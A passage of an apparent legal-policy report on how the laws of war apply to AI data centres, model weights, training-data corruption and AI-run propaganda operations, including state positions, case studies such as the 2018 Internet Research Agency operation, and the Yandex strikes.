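If B expects the loss of records to kill ten patients, a strike that causes a six-hour delay on a quiet front would be very hard to justify under either view. But if the 300 servers are guiding a missile attack on B's cities that night, and six hours without them would save hundreds of lives, the strike could be proportionate under both views. The ICRC's view would still require B to count the burnt servers and lost services. The choice between the two views will probably affect the outcome only when few people are at risk and the civilian damage is mostly to equipment and services.

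The hospitals' own backups also affect the calculation. If the hospitals can switch to them within minutes, B can expect fewer deaths, but B needs evidence that the backups exist and cannot assume that every hospital has one.

### Lost convenience and income

The rule of proportionality mentions death, injury and damage to objects, but not lost wages, cancelled orders or a week without online banking. Just Security finds agreement that mere inconvenience does not count, and gives the example of people in Dubai who had trouble reaching their banking data. Their trouble would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

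On that approach, much of what customers in the Emirates noticed after the March strikes would carry no legal weight. The services affected included the taxi and delivery platform Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, according to the digital rights group SMEX. The word "inconvenience" may understate the harm to a driver who lost a week's fares.

Commanders have a practical reason to leave out small disruptions, since almost any strike in a city delays traffic and closes shops, and they could not sensibly add up every late delivery. But lawyers have not settled whether a system that stops working without physical damage can ever count as civilian harm. The ICRC tells attackers to consider people who rely on a data centre for essential services, which suggests that a serious loss of service should count before anyone starves. That approach is better because, in a country that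 has largely given up cash, a month without card payments is more like losing the water supply than like a traffic delay. How long the failure lasts and whether people have another way to buy food should matter more than whether anything was physically damaged.

### Choosing the less harmful means

Even a proportionate strike is unlawful if B ignores a feasible way to achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. Before attacking, B must verify the target, assess the expected harm and look for ways to reduce it. It must call off or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* discusses, adds a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. This duty covers military operations as a whole, so B must consider the hospitals well before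 it chooses a weapon.

B must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning would let the staff leave and the hospitals print urgent records, but it would also let A's army switch to its second site before the missile arrived. An army can move computing work much faster than a factory can move its machines, provided a copy is ready elsewhere. B could therefore often argue that a specific warning would defeat the purpose of the strike. A short warning to the staff might still be possible, because people can leave a building in less than six hours.

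A cyber operation may do less harm than a missile. Just Security suggests that, where feasible, an attacker could cut off military access to data or disable particular servers instead of bombing the building. In the example, B might be able to suspend the army's 300 servers and leave the payments company and the hospitals running. If the army's backup would let it resume work elsewhere after six hours anyway, a six-hour cyber interruption would give B about the same advantage as the missile, which weakens B's case for permanent destruction in particular.

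This argument works under both views of the shared building. An attacker who follows the American and Israeli view need not spare the civilian servers for their own sake, but must spare the staff and patients where feasible. Moffet and Travers go further. Citing the Tallinn Manual, they say that a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data centre is indiscriminate if a more focused cyber tool could reach the military servers. They add that no bomb can single out particular servers unless the army houses them separately. A lawyer who regards the whole building as the target would not call the missile strike indiscriminate, because it would hit what B aimed at.

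The rule does not require B to try a cyber operation before every air strike. A cyber operation is a feasible alternative only if B has the means to carry it out in time, with a reasonable chance of success. If B would need months to prepare and the missile attacks are already under way, it has no real alternative. A reversible operation may also give B too little advantage, because A's engineers could restore the servers within minutes but could not replace a burnt hall so quickly. The cyber operation might itself harm civilians, for example if the disruption spread to the hospitals' systems.

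B's intelligence service may object that the operation would reveal its access to A's network, which it would rather keep for spying. Losing that access would be a military disadvantage, and B may take this into account. But if that were always enough to rule out the operation, the states best able to spare civilians would never have to do so. B should at least be able to explain why keeping the access matters more than the lives B could save by using it.

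### What A owes its own civilians

A must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. ICT4Peace argues that placing military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm harder to contain.

Just Security sets out several ways for a state to reduce the danger. The state can keep military work out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data and services. A state that needs a private provider can ask for physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon offers the Pentagon. If the army has to share a building, the state can at least keep military work away from health and banking services. In the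 example, A could move the hospital records to another hall even if the army and the payments company stayed together.

*In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026) points out that cloud providers often separate customers by software and access controls while running their work on the same physical hardware. This may help to contain a cyber operation, but it does not limit physical damage. A government that has bought a "separate" military cloud should therefore ask whether that cloud is housed in its own building.

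A government should also consider where a data centre stands. Moffet and Travers compare a military data centre to a munitions factory, which a state should not put in a residential area. Most data centres are already in less populated industrial zones because they need so much space, power and water. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge governments to spread data centres over a wider area. That helps civilians only if their services can move between sites. Yandex had several data centres and still lost customer data. A could require hospitals and payment companies to keep a working copy in another region or in a friendly country, and to practise switching to it. Data-storage laws like Russia's make this harder.

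Much of this has to happen before a war. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face once fighting starts. Sävland would like armed forces to use the laws of war to look for weaknesses in their own plans. For example, an officer who asked whether an enemy could lawfully bomb the army's cloud provider might learn that there was a hospital next door while there was still time to separate the two.

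### What is feasible for a cloud provider

The duty covers only feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, and a state may take military success into account when judging feasibility. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) likewise calls for physical or technical separation only "to the extent feasible". Moffet and Travers want a firmer duty of physical separation. UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether the law requires that much, and whether the state or the provider should take the necessary steps.

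The duty falls on states, so A cannot pass it to a company, though the company has to do much of the work. A's defence ministry knows which programs the army depends on, and the provider knows where they run and who else uses the building. To protect civilians, they must share that information and require in the contract that military and civilian programs be kept separate.

Moving 300 ordinary servers out of a hall of 10,000 is expensive but possible, especially if the government has a year to do it. The Intercept (2026) reports that providers already run cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon, so a large, rich military would struggle to argue that separating military from civilian computing is technically impossible. But a small country that has just been invaded may have to rent whatever computing is available that week, and building a new data centre could take longer than the war.

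Advanced AI makes separation harder because armies may want chips that only commercial providers have in large numbers. Israel has defended its use of commercial clouds by arguing that its own data centres could not supply the same capabilities. That argument is stronger for training a large model than for running a finished one, because an army can often run its own copy on far fewer chips. A could therefore let a company train a model in the company's usual data centre and then host the military version elsewhere. If the army needed the company's cluster for retraining, A could at least move essential civilian services out of that data centre first.

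Moffet and Travers ask whether armies that share clouds with hospitals and schools risk using the population as a "digital shield". The legal ban on human shields covers deliberately using civilians to protect military targets, and a ministry that rents cheap cloud computing does not necessarily intend that. A government that moved its targeting model into a hospital group's data centre after the enemy threatened to attack the model would be much harder to excuse. Even then, B would owe the patients proportionality and precautions, because they do not lose their protection when their own government puts them in danger.

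### Whether separation exposes the army

An obvious objection to separation is that it makes the military target easier to identify. If A puts all its military computing in one building, B no longer has to guess which hall to strike. The strike also becomes easier to justify, because the building holds no hospital records and few civilians are nearby.

The objection is right about the danger to the army, but the rule is partly meant to make civilians safer even if the army is less safe as a result. Soldiers may hide their equipment and keep its location secret, but they have no right to make an attack unlawful by surrounding the equipment with patients. Separation also doesn't require marking the building. The Intercept notes that providers keep quiet about the locations of their military cloud regions, and a plain building with a single customer can remain secret for some time.

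A dedicated site is also easier to defend. A can reinforce the building and place air defences beside it, which would be unwise next to a hospital group's data centre. It can also divide the work among several military sites so that losing one does not stop the army. Hiding in a commercial cloud offers less protection than it seems to, because an enemy that suspects military use but cannot tell which data hall the army uses may bomb several, harming civilians.

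Separation protects the remaining civilian sites only if the enemy believes they are civilian and cares about the difference. A cannot open every server hall to B's inspectors, but it can adopt and follow a public policy of keeping military work out of data centres that serve hospitals. Zhou mentions work on a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross on an ambulance, which would identify protected medical and humanitarian systems. Such an emblem would mark the hospitals' systems but not the army's sites. It would need strict policing, because if a targeting model were found on one system carrying the emblem, attackers would doubt all the others.

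## Cyber operations in war: what counts as an attack, and whether data is protected

The ban on attacking civilian objects, the rule of proportionality and most of the duties of precaution apply only to an "attack". A missile strike on State A's data centre is plainly an attack. If State B instead hacks the data centre without breaking anything, the rules that apply depend on whether the hack counts as an "attack" and whether data counts as an "object". If data is an object, deleting civilian data can be unlawful even though every machine still works.

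Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, in offence or defence. This is separate from an "armed attack" under the UN Charter. Lawyers widely accept that an act can be violent because of its effects, even if its means are not. A cyber operation is therefore an attack if the state carrying it out can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or cause physical damage. Indirect harm counts too. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, which CCDCOE, the ICRC and four other institutions support, gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation cut off their hospital's electricity.

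Biggio and Kastelic point out that few known cyber operations have caused physical harm. Far more have disrupted services or caused economic loss, and governments disagree about whether those operations are attacks.

### Three readings of "attack"

Israel takes the narrowest view, under which a cyber operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or more than trivial physical damage. Loss of function counts only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it, as when a power cut at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. Israel argues that armies have never treated electronic warfare, psychological operations or economic sanctions as attacks, and that no different rule has developed for hacking. Denmark and Peru also require physical damage. On this view, B could shut down A's civilian AI services for a month without it counting as an attack, as long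 as B did not expect the shutdown to hurt anyone or physically damage anything.

France also counts loss of function, so a cyber operation is an attack if the targeted system no longer provides the service it was set up for, even temporarily. If the effect is temporary or reversible, however, France counts it only if the victim has to act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight* describes a Toolkit scenario that draws a similar line. Hackers make a civil registry's website unreachable for ten days, which does not appear to be an attack because the site recovers as soon as they stop. When they permanently delete the registry's records and backups and ruin its software, the operation is an attack.

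Costa Rica goes further and counts any disabling of a computer, system or network as an attack, whether "temporary or permanent, reversible or not". It gives the example of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The ICRC's definition is almost as broad and covers any operation designed to disable a computer or a network, whether by cyber or physical means.

Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions on cyberspace. Twelve take a broad view of it, six take a restrictive one, and the other six do not elaborate or want further study. Sorting them takes some judgment, as New Zealand's position shows. It refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". The Toolkit lists New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function, but Biggio and Kastelic think New Zealand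 means only permanent and irreversible loss, and class it as restrictive.

The broad view therefore has more support among governments that have taken a position, but most have not taken one, and the leading AI powers have not endorsed it. The United States tells states to consider factors including whether the effects are "kinetic or non-kinetic" and how extensive they are, but does not say how much weight each factor carries. Neither China nor Russia is among the 20 governments that the Toolkit had quoted by 2024.

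### Whether data is an object

If data is an object, deleting it destroys an object, so Biggio and Kastelic conclude that the deletion would be an attack even without physical damage. Only 11 states have addressed this question.

| Question | Narrow view | Broad view | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an attack? | Six states: Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel and New Zealand | Twelve, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia | Six |
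| Is data an object? | Two say no: Denmark and Israel | Seven say yes, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany | Two |

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 12* draws on other documents and adds Chile to the states that say no, and Finland, Norway and Romania to those that say yes.

Denmark and Israel argue that an object is something people can see and touch. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual agreed, relying on a 1987 ICRC commentary on the Protocol that described an object as "visible and tangible". Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, replies that the commentary was distinguishing things from aims, such as victory. The commentary was not written with data in mind. It mentions computers only twice and came out two years before the World Wide Web was invented.

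Mačák also compares the Protocol's official languages. The French and Spanish texts use the word *bien*, meaning a good or a piece of property, and some French-speaking jurisdictions, such as Quebec, expressly recognise intangible *biens*. The Chinese text weakens the case for treating data as an object, because its word ordinarily means a physical thing. Mačák argues more persuasively that the meaning of a treaty's terms can change. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that when states put a generic term into a treaty of unlimited duration, they presumably intended its meaning to evolve. In the Protocol's rules on targeting, an object is something that an attacker can destroy, capture or neutralise, and whether a dataset still exists is a question of fact, as it is for a bridge.

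These arguments show that the word "object" can include data, but not that states have agreed that it does. The argument from the law's purpose is stronger. If A keeps its pension records on paper, B may not burn the archive. If A scans the records and throws away the paper, on the narrow view B can delete them without destroying any object, although the pensioners lose the same thing. The ICRC calls this a gap in protection. Its list of essential civilian data includes medical and social security records, bank accounts, tax records, companies' client files and election lists.

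In July 2026 the ICRC asked UN members to focus on operations that cause non-physical damage and on the protection of data. Zhou describes a parallel effort by Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC, who published a first draft of practical guidance on cyber operations in April. In November the ICRC announced wider guidance on respecting the law of war (*More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war*, 2026). Guidance can bring governments' views closer, but it cannot make Israel or Denmark change its reading of the treaty.

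### Whether a broad reading forbids too much

Michael Schmitt objected that if all data were an object, deleting a single harmless email would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object, and that governments would not accept a rule that stopped so much of what they do. Mačák answers that a harmless paper letter is also an object, and nobody thinks this makes war impossible. Armies do not plan operations to destroy one letter. If a letter burns when they attack a post office occupied by enemy troops, its loss is incidental damage, which the proportionality rule allows unless the total damage of this kind is excessive. The same could apply to an email lost in an operation against a military server.

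This is a good answer for data, but a weaker one for Costa Rica's definition of attack. An army may well want to interrupt a civilian service for a few minutes, for example to stop people posting photographs of its troops. If any interruption is an attack, that operation is as unlawful as bombing the company's office. France's test avoids this result but can exclude long outages. B could keep A's payment system offline for a month without committing an attack, provided that the system then recovered by itself, while a fault that took an engineer an hour to repair would be an attack. A better test would also count any outage that lasts long enough to do serious harm, however it ends.

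Another worry, that strict rules on hacking would push armies back to bombs, does not apply to a civilian data centre, which B may not bomb on any view. The worry is that if a commander needs the same legal checks to delete a file as to fire a missile, the missile may seem simpler. Since bombing the data centre is already forbidden, the narrow reading would only add permission to hack it.

If the data centre is a military objective, B may use either means, though the duty of precaution already favours the one that does less harm to civilians. Biggio and Kastelic suggest that treating data as an object could strengthen this duty. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one it can attack with least danger to civilians. If the army's data is an objective in its own right, B may have to delete the data and leave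 the building standing. This reading would also require B to count the civilian data that a fire would destroy, which makes the missile harder to justify.

### Three operations under each view

Suppose A and B are at war and B carries out three operations against purely civilian AI systems in A. B does not expect anyone to get hurt or any equipment to break.

- **Erased weights.** A company has finished training a model but has not released it. B deletes every copy of the weights.
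- **A day's outage.** People cannot reach a hosted model for a day. The service then returns without repairs, and no data is lost.
- **Wrong answers.** B alters the weights of a model that is already in use, and many of its answers are now wrong.

Since the targets are civilian, any operation that counts as an attack is unlawful.

| What an attack requires | Is data an object? | Erased weights | A day's outage | Wrong answers |
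|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | No | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Physical harm | Yes | Attack only if erasing data counts as damage | Not an attack | Attack only if altering data counts as damage |
| Loss of function that the victim must repair | No | Doubtful, since no service stops | Not an attack | Attack if the model no longer does its job |
| Loss of function that the victim must repair | Yes | Attack | Not an attack | Attack |
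| Any disabling | No | Doubtful, since no service stops | Attack | Attack if the model no longer does its job |
| Any disabling | Yes | Attack | Attack | Attack |

The second row is mostly theoretical. None of the states that Biggio and Kastelic name as treating data as an object requires physical harm for an operation to count as an attack. A state that held both views might say that erasing data is not an attack, because data is intangible and erasing it does no physical damage.

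Whether data is an object matters most for the erased weights. The company has lost its product, but its servers still work and no customer has noticed. If the model had been in service, deleting the weights would have shut it down until the company reinstalled it, and France would consider that an attack whether or not data is an object. Germany can avoid the question because its definition of attack includes harmful effects on stored information.

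Whether data is protected does not affect the legal analysis of the outage, because B does not delete or change any data. If a hospital relied on the model to sort emergency patients and B could foresee that some would die, the outage would count as an attack under every view.

The altered model is the hardest case because it is still running. France asks whether a system still provides the service it was set up for. A translation model fails that test if it reverses the meaning of every third sentence, but not if it has only become slightly worse at chess. All models make mistakes, so A would have to show how much worse this one had become. That is fairly easy if the company has a clean copy for comparison, but without one the company might not be able to tell sabotage from its own poor engineering.

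B might instead corrupt the training data, so that a clean copy never exists. The legal scholar Samuel White writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that this may be an attack if B does it during an armed conflict and can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm comes later. White adds that corrupted data can be extremely difficult or impossible to remove from a finished model, and that it rarely stays within one system because civilian and military developers reuse each other's datasets. If B corrupted the data before the war began, the law of armed conflict does not apply retroactively, and only the peacetime rules cover the act.

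When an altered model injures someone, B may blame the people who relied on it. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, addresses this problem for military AI with a test based on foreseeable harm. If the side that interferes with a system can foresee harmful consequences, its interference may be an attack, and the main responsibility for precautions may pass to it from the system's user. The test also makes sense for civilian models. Making a recipe assistant recommend too much salt isn't an attack, but altering a model that helps nurses calculate doses is one, even on Israel's view, because B can foresee that patients will be injured.

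### What is special about weights

Legal writing about data mostly concerns records and software, and model weights resemble both. They are a stored file of numbers, like a database, but the model cannot do anything without them, like a program. The distinction between content and code could matter because Mačák includes content such as tax records, whereas Heather Harrison Dinniss, another lawyer who favours a broad reading, confines her argument to the code that makes systems work. Weights should qualify even on Dinniss's version, because they determine what a model does.

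The ICRC's argument gives less support to a developer whose model is merely popular or valuable, because it is about essential civilian data, and people don't depend on the weights of an image generator as they do on pension records. Such a developer would do better to rely on the positions of states that protect civilian data in general, as the Toolkit understands Germany and Finland to do. Costa Rica's position may also help, since its list of civilian data includes corporate data.

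Weights are expensive to make and cheap to copy. Suppose a company spent 100 days training a model, has five copies of the weights, and can restore a lost copy in an hour. If B deletes one copy, the company loses an hour, but if B deletes all five, the company has to spend another 100 days training the model. With physical goods, the loss is usually proportional to the amount destroyed, so burning one of five warehouses destroys about a fifth of the stock.

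Each copy of the weights should count as a civilian object even if other copies survive, just as a printed book is a civilian object even if shops stock the same title. Otherwise B could delete the copies one at a time and call each deletion harmless, and therefore lawful, until it reached the last. Surviving copies can still affect whether a deletion is an attack. Israel and Canada both exclude trivial effects from their definitions of attack, and the effect may well be trivial if one engineer can restore the copy in an hour. Surviving copies also matter when B attacks a military system and expects to destroy civilian weights stored beside it, since B has to count much less harm if the owner can quickly restore them.

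Whether the operation is an attack then depends on what B could reasonably expect. B may know that the developer is careful and assume that there is a backup, but it cannot easily see a copy on a disconnected drive. If B tries to erase every copy and misses one, the operation should still count as an attack, because the test concerns expected effects. Publicly released weights are a simpler case, since thousands of people may have copies. But a hospital that has adapted a public model to its own patients may hold the only copy of the adapted version.

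The status of data also matters when the model is military. If data is an object, B may delete the weights only if that offers a definite military advantage, which is unlikely while other copies survive. If it is not, B does not have to show any advantage. The difference matters more for civilian files on the same system. On the broad reading, wiping everything without distinguishing civilian from military data would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. On the narrow reading, B could ignore the civilian files unless losing them was likely to cause physical harm.

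Stealing a model's weights generally does not count as an attack. Germany and Costa Rica both define attacks broadly, but expressly exclude the mere copying of data. Theft could still hurt a developer more than deletion, because a backup helps only with deletion. The rules on attack protect a model from being destroyed or disabled, but do little to keep it secret.

### Data protected on any view

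Some civilian data is protected even if data is not an object and "attack" means only physical harm. Belligerents must respect and protect medical services and humanitarian relief work at all times. Zhou notes that states and experts have recognised in discussions that such rules extend to the data those activities rely on. B therefore may not delete a hospital's patient records or an aid agency's lists of people who need food. The special protection of objects indispensable to civilian survival, such as drinking water installations, should also cover the data they need to function.

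These rules protect some AI models because of what they are used for. A model that reads scans in A's hospitals is part of a medical service, so B may not delete or corrupt its weights. The case for protecting a general chatbot that doctors occasionally consult is much weaker, because otherwise nearly every popular model would count as medical. Hospitals could strengthen that case by running their own copy of the chatbot, which would also keep working if B disrupted the public service.

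Other civilian data has weaker protection. The duty of constant care applies even to operations that are not attacks, and the Cyber Law Toolkit finds no way to reconcile an operation aimed at a civil registry with this duty, according to ComplexDiscovery. Article 48 of the Protocol also requires belligerents to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. Read literally, this forbids B to target a civilian model by any means. But the Toolkit notes that not everyone accepts this part of the article as customary law, so it may not bind states outside the Protocol. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, said in 2016 that a cyber operation that destroys enemy property without being an attack must be "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". This rule could protect a company's weights if they are property, but most of the Tallinn experts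 thought that data is not, strictly speaking, property.

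## AI propaganda and content pipelines as targets

Suppose State A pays a company to run 5,000 social media accounts that pose as voters in State B. A language model writes their posts and their rebuttals to anyone who replies. B wants to shut the operation down, even though it disables nothing in B and could do harm only through what people there come to believe.

### Hostile content and unlawful content

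In peacetime, a state may take countermeasures against another only if the other has already broken international law, and most propaganda does not break it. Governments have broadcast to each other's citizens since the early days of radio, and no general rule forbids one government to lie about another. Just Security's *U.S. Offensive Cyber Operations against Economic Cyber Intrusions* applies the same rule to hacking companies for commercial secrets and finds that, in most cases, the victim state could respond only with acts that are lawful in themselves.

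Some content is plainly unlawful. The Genocide Convention forbids direct and public incitement to genocide, so A would breach it if its officials used a model to produce such incitement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. That rule is weaker because it requires A only to pass a domestic law, and the United States accepted it only with a reservation protecting free speech.

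Interference in an election is unlawful if it changes the count or stops the vote, and Britain and the United States both treat it as prohibited intervention. A pipeline that sent B's voters the wrong polling date would come close to that. Persuasion is much harder to classify. Ohlin (2021) finds that the classification of Russia's interference in the 2016 American election depends on whether one defines coercion narrowly or broadly, which international law does little to settle. On a narrow definition, nobody coerced an American who read a troll's post and then voted freely. Schmitt (2018), in *Virtual Disenfranchisement*, suggests that secret trolling might still be coercive, because voters cannot fairly weigh a message if they do not know who sent it.

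Ohlin prefers self-determination, a people's right to choose its own government, as the legal basis. This fits A's 5,000 accounts better than coercion does. Ohlin's objection is to foreigners posing as members of the electorate, so it does not apply to a foreign broadcaster that speaks under its own name. But this is a scholar's argument, not settled law, and B would take a risk by relying on it.

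B would also have to keep its response proportionate to an injury that may be small. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers from nearly 1,500 American Twitter users with the Russian posts that could have reached them in 2016. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Modern language models may persuade better than the trolls of 2016 did, but B would need evidence that A's models had done so.

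### The American operation of 2018

The best-known case of a state disrupting a rival's propaganda operation took place during the American midterm elections of November 2018. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind many of the fake American accounts of 2016. The Los Angeles Times (2019) carried the first detailed account, a Washington Post report based on anonymous officials. The officials said the disruption lasted through election day and for about a day afterwards, to stop the trolls from casting doubt on the results during the vote count. Since October, Cyber Command had also been messaging individual trolls and Russian military hackers to show that it knew their real names. Some of the company's managers were worried enough to look for leakers among their staff.

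Officials disagreed about how much this achieved. One source said that Cyber Command "basically took the IRA offline", and Senator Mike Rounds credited it with preventing serious intrusions. Another official doubted that it would persuade "the decision-maker at the top". The political scientist Thomas Rid called such an operation a pinprick, and *US Hackers' Strike on Russian Trolls Sends a Message* (Greenberg, 2019) described the effect as immediate but temporary. Nobody outside the company knows what the trolls would have posted in those two days, so the claim that the operation protected the election is impossible to test.

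The Federal News Agency, a Russian outlet that journalists have linked to the troll factory, gave yet another account. It said the attack disabled two of the four hard drives in an office server and erased data on servers it leased in Sweden and Estonia. The agency stayed online and called the attack a "complete failure", according to Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's ‘troll factory’ says it was targeted* (2019). It had as much reason to play down the damage as American officials had to boast about it.

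R Street Institute's *The New Contours of Cyber Conflict* points out that a missile aimed at the same building would have been an armed attack. Cutting a company's connection for two days falls far below that threshold. It probably wasn't unlawful intervention either, since Russia can hardly claim a right to decide freely whether to pose as American voters. Whether it violated Russia's sovereignty is harder to settle, because governments disagree about what sovereignty prohibits. France would call the operation a breach because it made a system unavailable, while on the American view it need not have been unlawful. The Pentagon's general counsel explained the department's legal thinking on such operations in a March 2020 speech, which Just Security described as the Trump administration's most significant public statement on the subject up to that point.

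If the United States did need a legal excuse, a countermeasure would have been a doubtful one. American officials believed that the Internet Research Agency worked on behalf of the Kremlin. In 2019 its financier, Yevgeny Prigozhin, denied any connection with it, and in 2023 he said he had founded it, but neither statement shows that the Russian state directed its work. The officials also spoke of adding "friction", but a countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with the law.

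If the Russian account is accurate, Cyber Command deleted files on servers in Sweden and Estonia, two friendly countries, and no wrong by Russia would excuse a breach of their rights. The United States had faced a similar problem in 2016, before it removed Islamic State propaganda from servers abroad. Some military leaders argued that the law did not require them to notify the host countries and that a warning might leak. Washington eventually told several of those countries.

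### Closing accounts, seizing domains and imposing sanctions

B has several options that do not involve breaking into systems in A. Companies can cut off a pipeline that uses their services. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, share or like a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled state campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state. Two months later OpenAI reported closing accounts, probably of Russian origin, that had used ChatGPT to write posts in German about Germany's federal election that year.

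A case that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows the limits of this approach. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account. ChatGPT's refusal may have made the work slower or worse, but an operation that can run an open-weight model on its own computers can continue without access to an American company's service.

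Courts can authorise action against the domains and accounts that a propaganda operation uses. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm that used AI to create fictitious Americans. According to the department, an editor at the state broadcaster RT had organised the development of the software, and an officer of Russia's security service was involved in running the network. X suspended the accounts. The authorities used American warrants against services within their reach, so they did not need to enter a server in Russia. A court also had to see evidence first, which no court had publicly done before the 2018 operation.

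CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* discusses public attribution, travel bans and asset freezes as responses allies can take together. Such measures are usually retorsion, which does not require a prior wrongful act. They rarely stop further posts, but they can make it harder for the operators to hire staff and pay for servers.

Another approach is to regulate the platforms where the posts appear. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess and act against systemic risks, which can include foreign bot networks. The act also gives researchers a right to platform data. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* ("Sand in the gears of the disinformation machine?"), notes that platforms often refuse researchers' requests for data and the procedure can be slow. Enforcing that right would help B more than a raid on A's servers, because without the data B cannot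 tell how large the operation is or whether a raid has worked.

If A's pipeline runs on A's own computers and spreads incitement that the platforms will not remove, B has a better argument for disrupting it directly. Even then, a brief, reversible interruption would be much easier to defend than wiping the servers.

### Broadcasters as targets in war

B has more freedom to attack during a war, but it may not attack a server merely because the server spreads propaganda. The leading case is NATO's bombing of Radio Television of Serbia in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, which killed 16 people. NATO said the station's equipment was part of the Yugoslav military's communications network. Some NATO leaders also complained about the station's propaganda.

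In 2000, a committee set up by the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the bombing, which had taken the station off air for only hours. The committee accepted that NATO could lawfully attack the station to disrupt military communications, but did not accept propaganda alone as a justification. Silencing the station might have weakened public morale and support for the government, but the committee thought this unlikely to offer the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the law requires. It concluded that stopping propaganda had been a secondary aim, found the number of deaths high but not clearly disproportionate, and recommended no investigation.

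Critics have faulted the committee for relying heavily on NATO's own statements, and its recommendation is not a court judgment. But its distinction follows from the definition of a military objective. A news programme that persuades people to support a war is too far from the fighting to count as an effective contribution to military action, and so are 10,000 posts by a language model that do the same.

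If A's army also sends orders through the propaganda servers, the servers can become a military objective, but B cannot count silencing the propaganda as part of the military gain. A pipeline's content can also contribute to military action. In March 2022 hackers placed a deepfake on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. Using a server to regularly send false orders to B's troops is much closer to electronic warfare than to journalism. Members of A's armed forces who work in a propaganda unit are lawful targets because they are soldiers, but a civilian who writes slogans at home is not a lawful target.

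The committee also said that media used to incite crimes, as in Rwanda, can be a legitimate target. During the 1994 genocide, the Rwandan station RTLM urged listeners to kill Tutsi and sometimes named people and gave their locations. A station that guides killers to their victims plays a direct part in the violence. It is less clear how general calls to hatred, even criminal ones, contribute to military action. Either way, jamming would usually be the better response because it stops the broadcast without killing the technicians. The United States considered jamming RTLM but decided against it, partly because of the cost.

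Governments still mix military and propaganda justifications for attacking broadcasters. When Israel bombed Iran's state broadcaster during a live programme in June 2025, its military said Iranian forces were using the building, while its defence minister called the station a mouthpiece for propaganda and incitement. Only military use could make the building a lawful target, and that claim would need evidence.

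Hacking an enemy's media may be easier to justify than bombing it. In one incident in the Cyber Law Toolkit, rebels delete all the data of a state press agency and fill its websites with calls to defect. If data counts as an object, this looks like an unlawful attack on a civilian object. The Toolkit suggests that customary law may now permit psychological operations against enemy populations, because states have conducted them for so long with so little objection. That argument could plausibly justify replacing a home page for a day, but it is a poor defence of deleting the agency's archive, because the rebels could have spread their message without deleting it.

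### Did the Yandex strikes silence Russian bots?

On 12 October, the day after Ukraine's third strike on a Yandex data centre, Zelensky said at a conference in Warsaw that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer bots. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) describes how the idea had already spread. People claimed that accounts supporting Germany's far-right AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had suddenly gone quiet. *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) is a typical headline from the following day.

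The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites and publishes data on internet traffic. It showed that automated requests from Yandex's network had dropped to about 0.4 per cent of their recent peak. The chart was genuine, but the bots it counted were programs that visit websites. Yandex's are mostly crawlers that collect pages for its search engine. "Bot" can also mean a social bot, a fake person on a platform such as X. Holnburger explains that Cloudflare can hardly measure these. Radauskas (2026), in *Yandex bot traffic drop isn't a Russian bot farm collapse*, also attributes the fall to stalled crawling.

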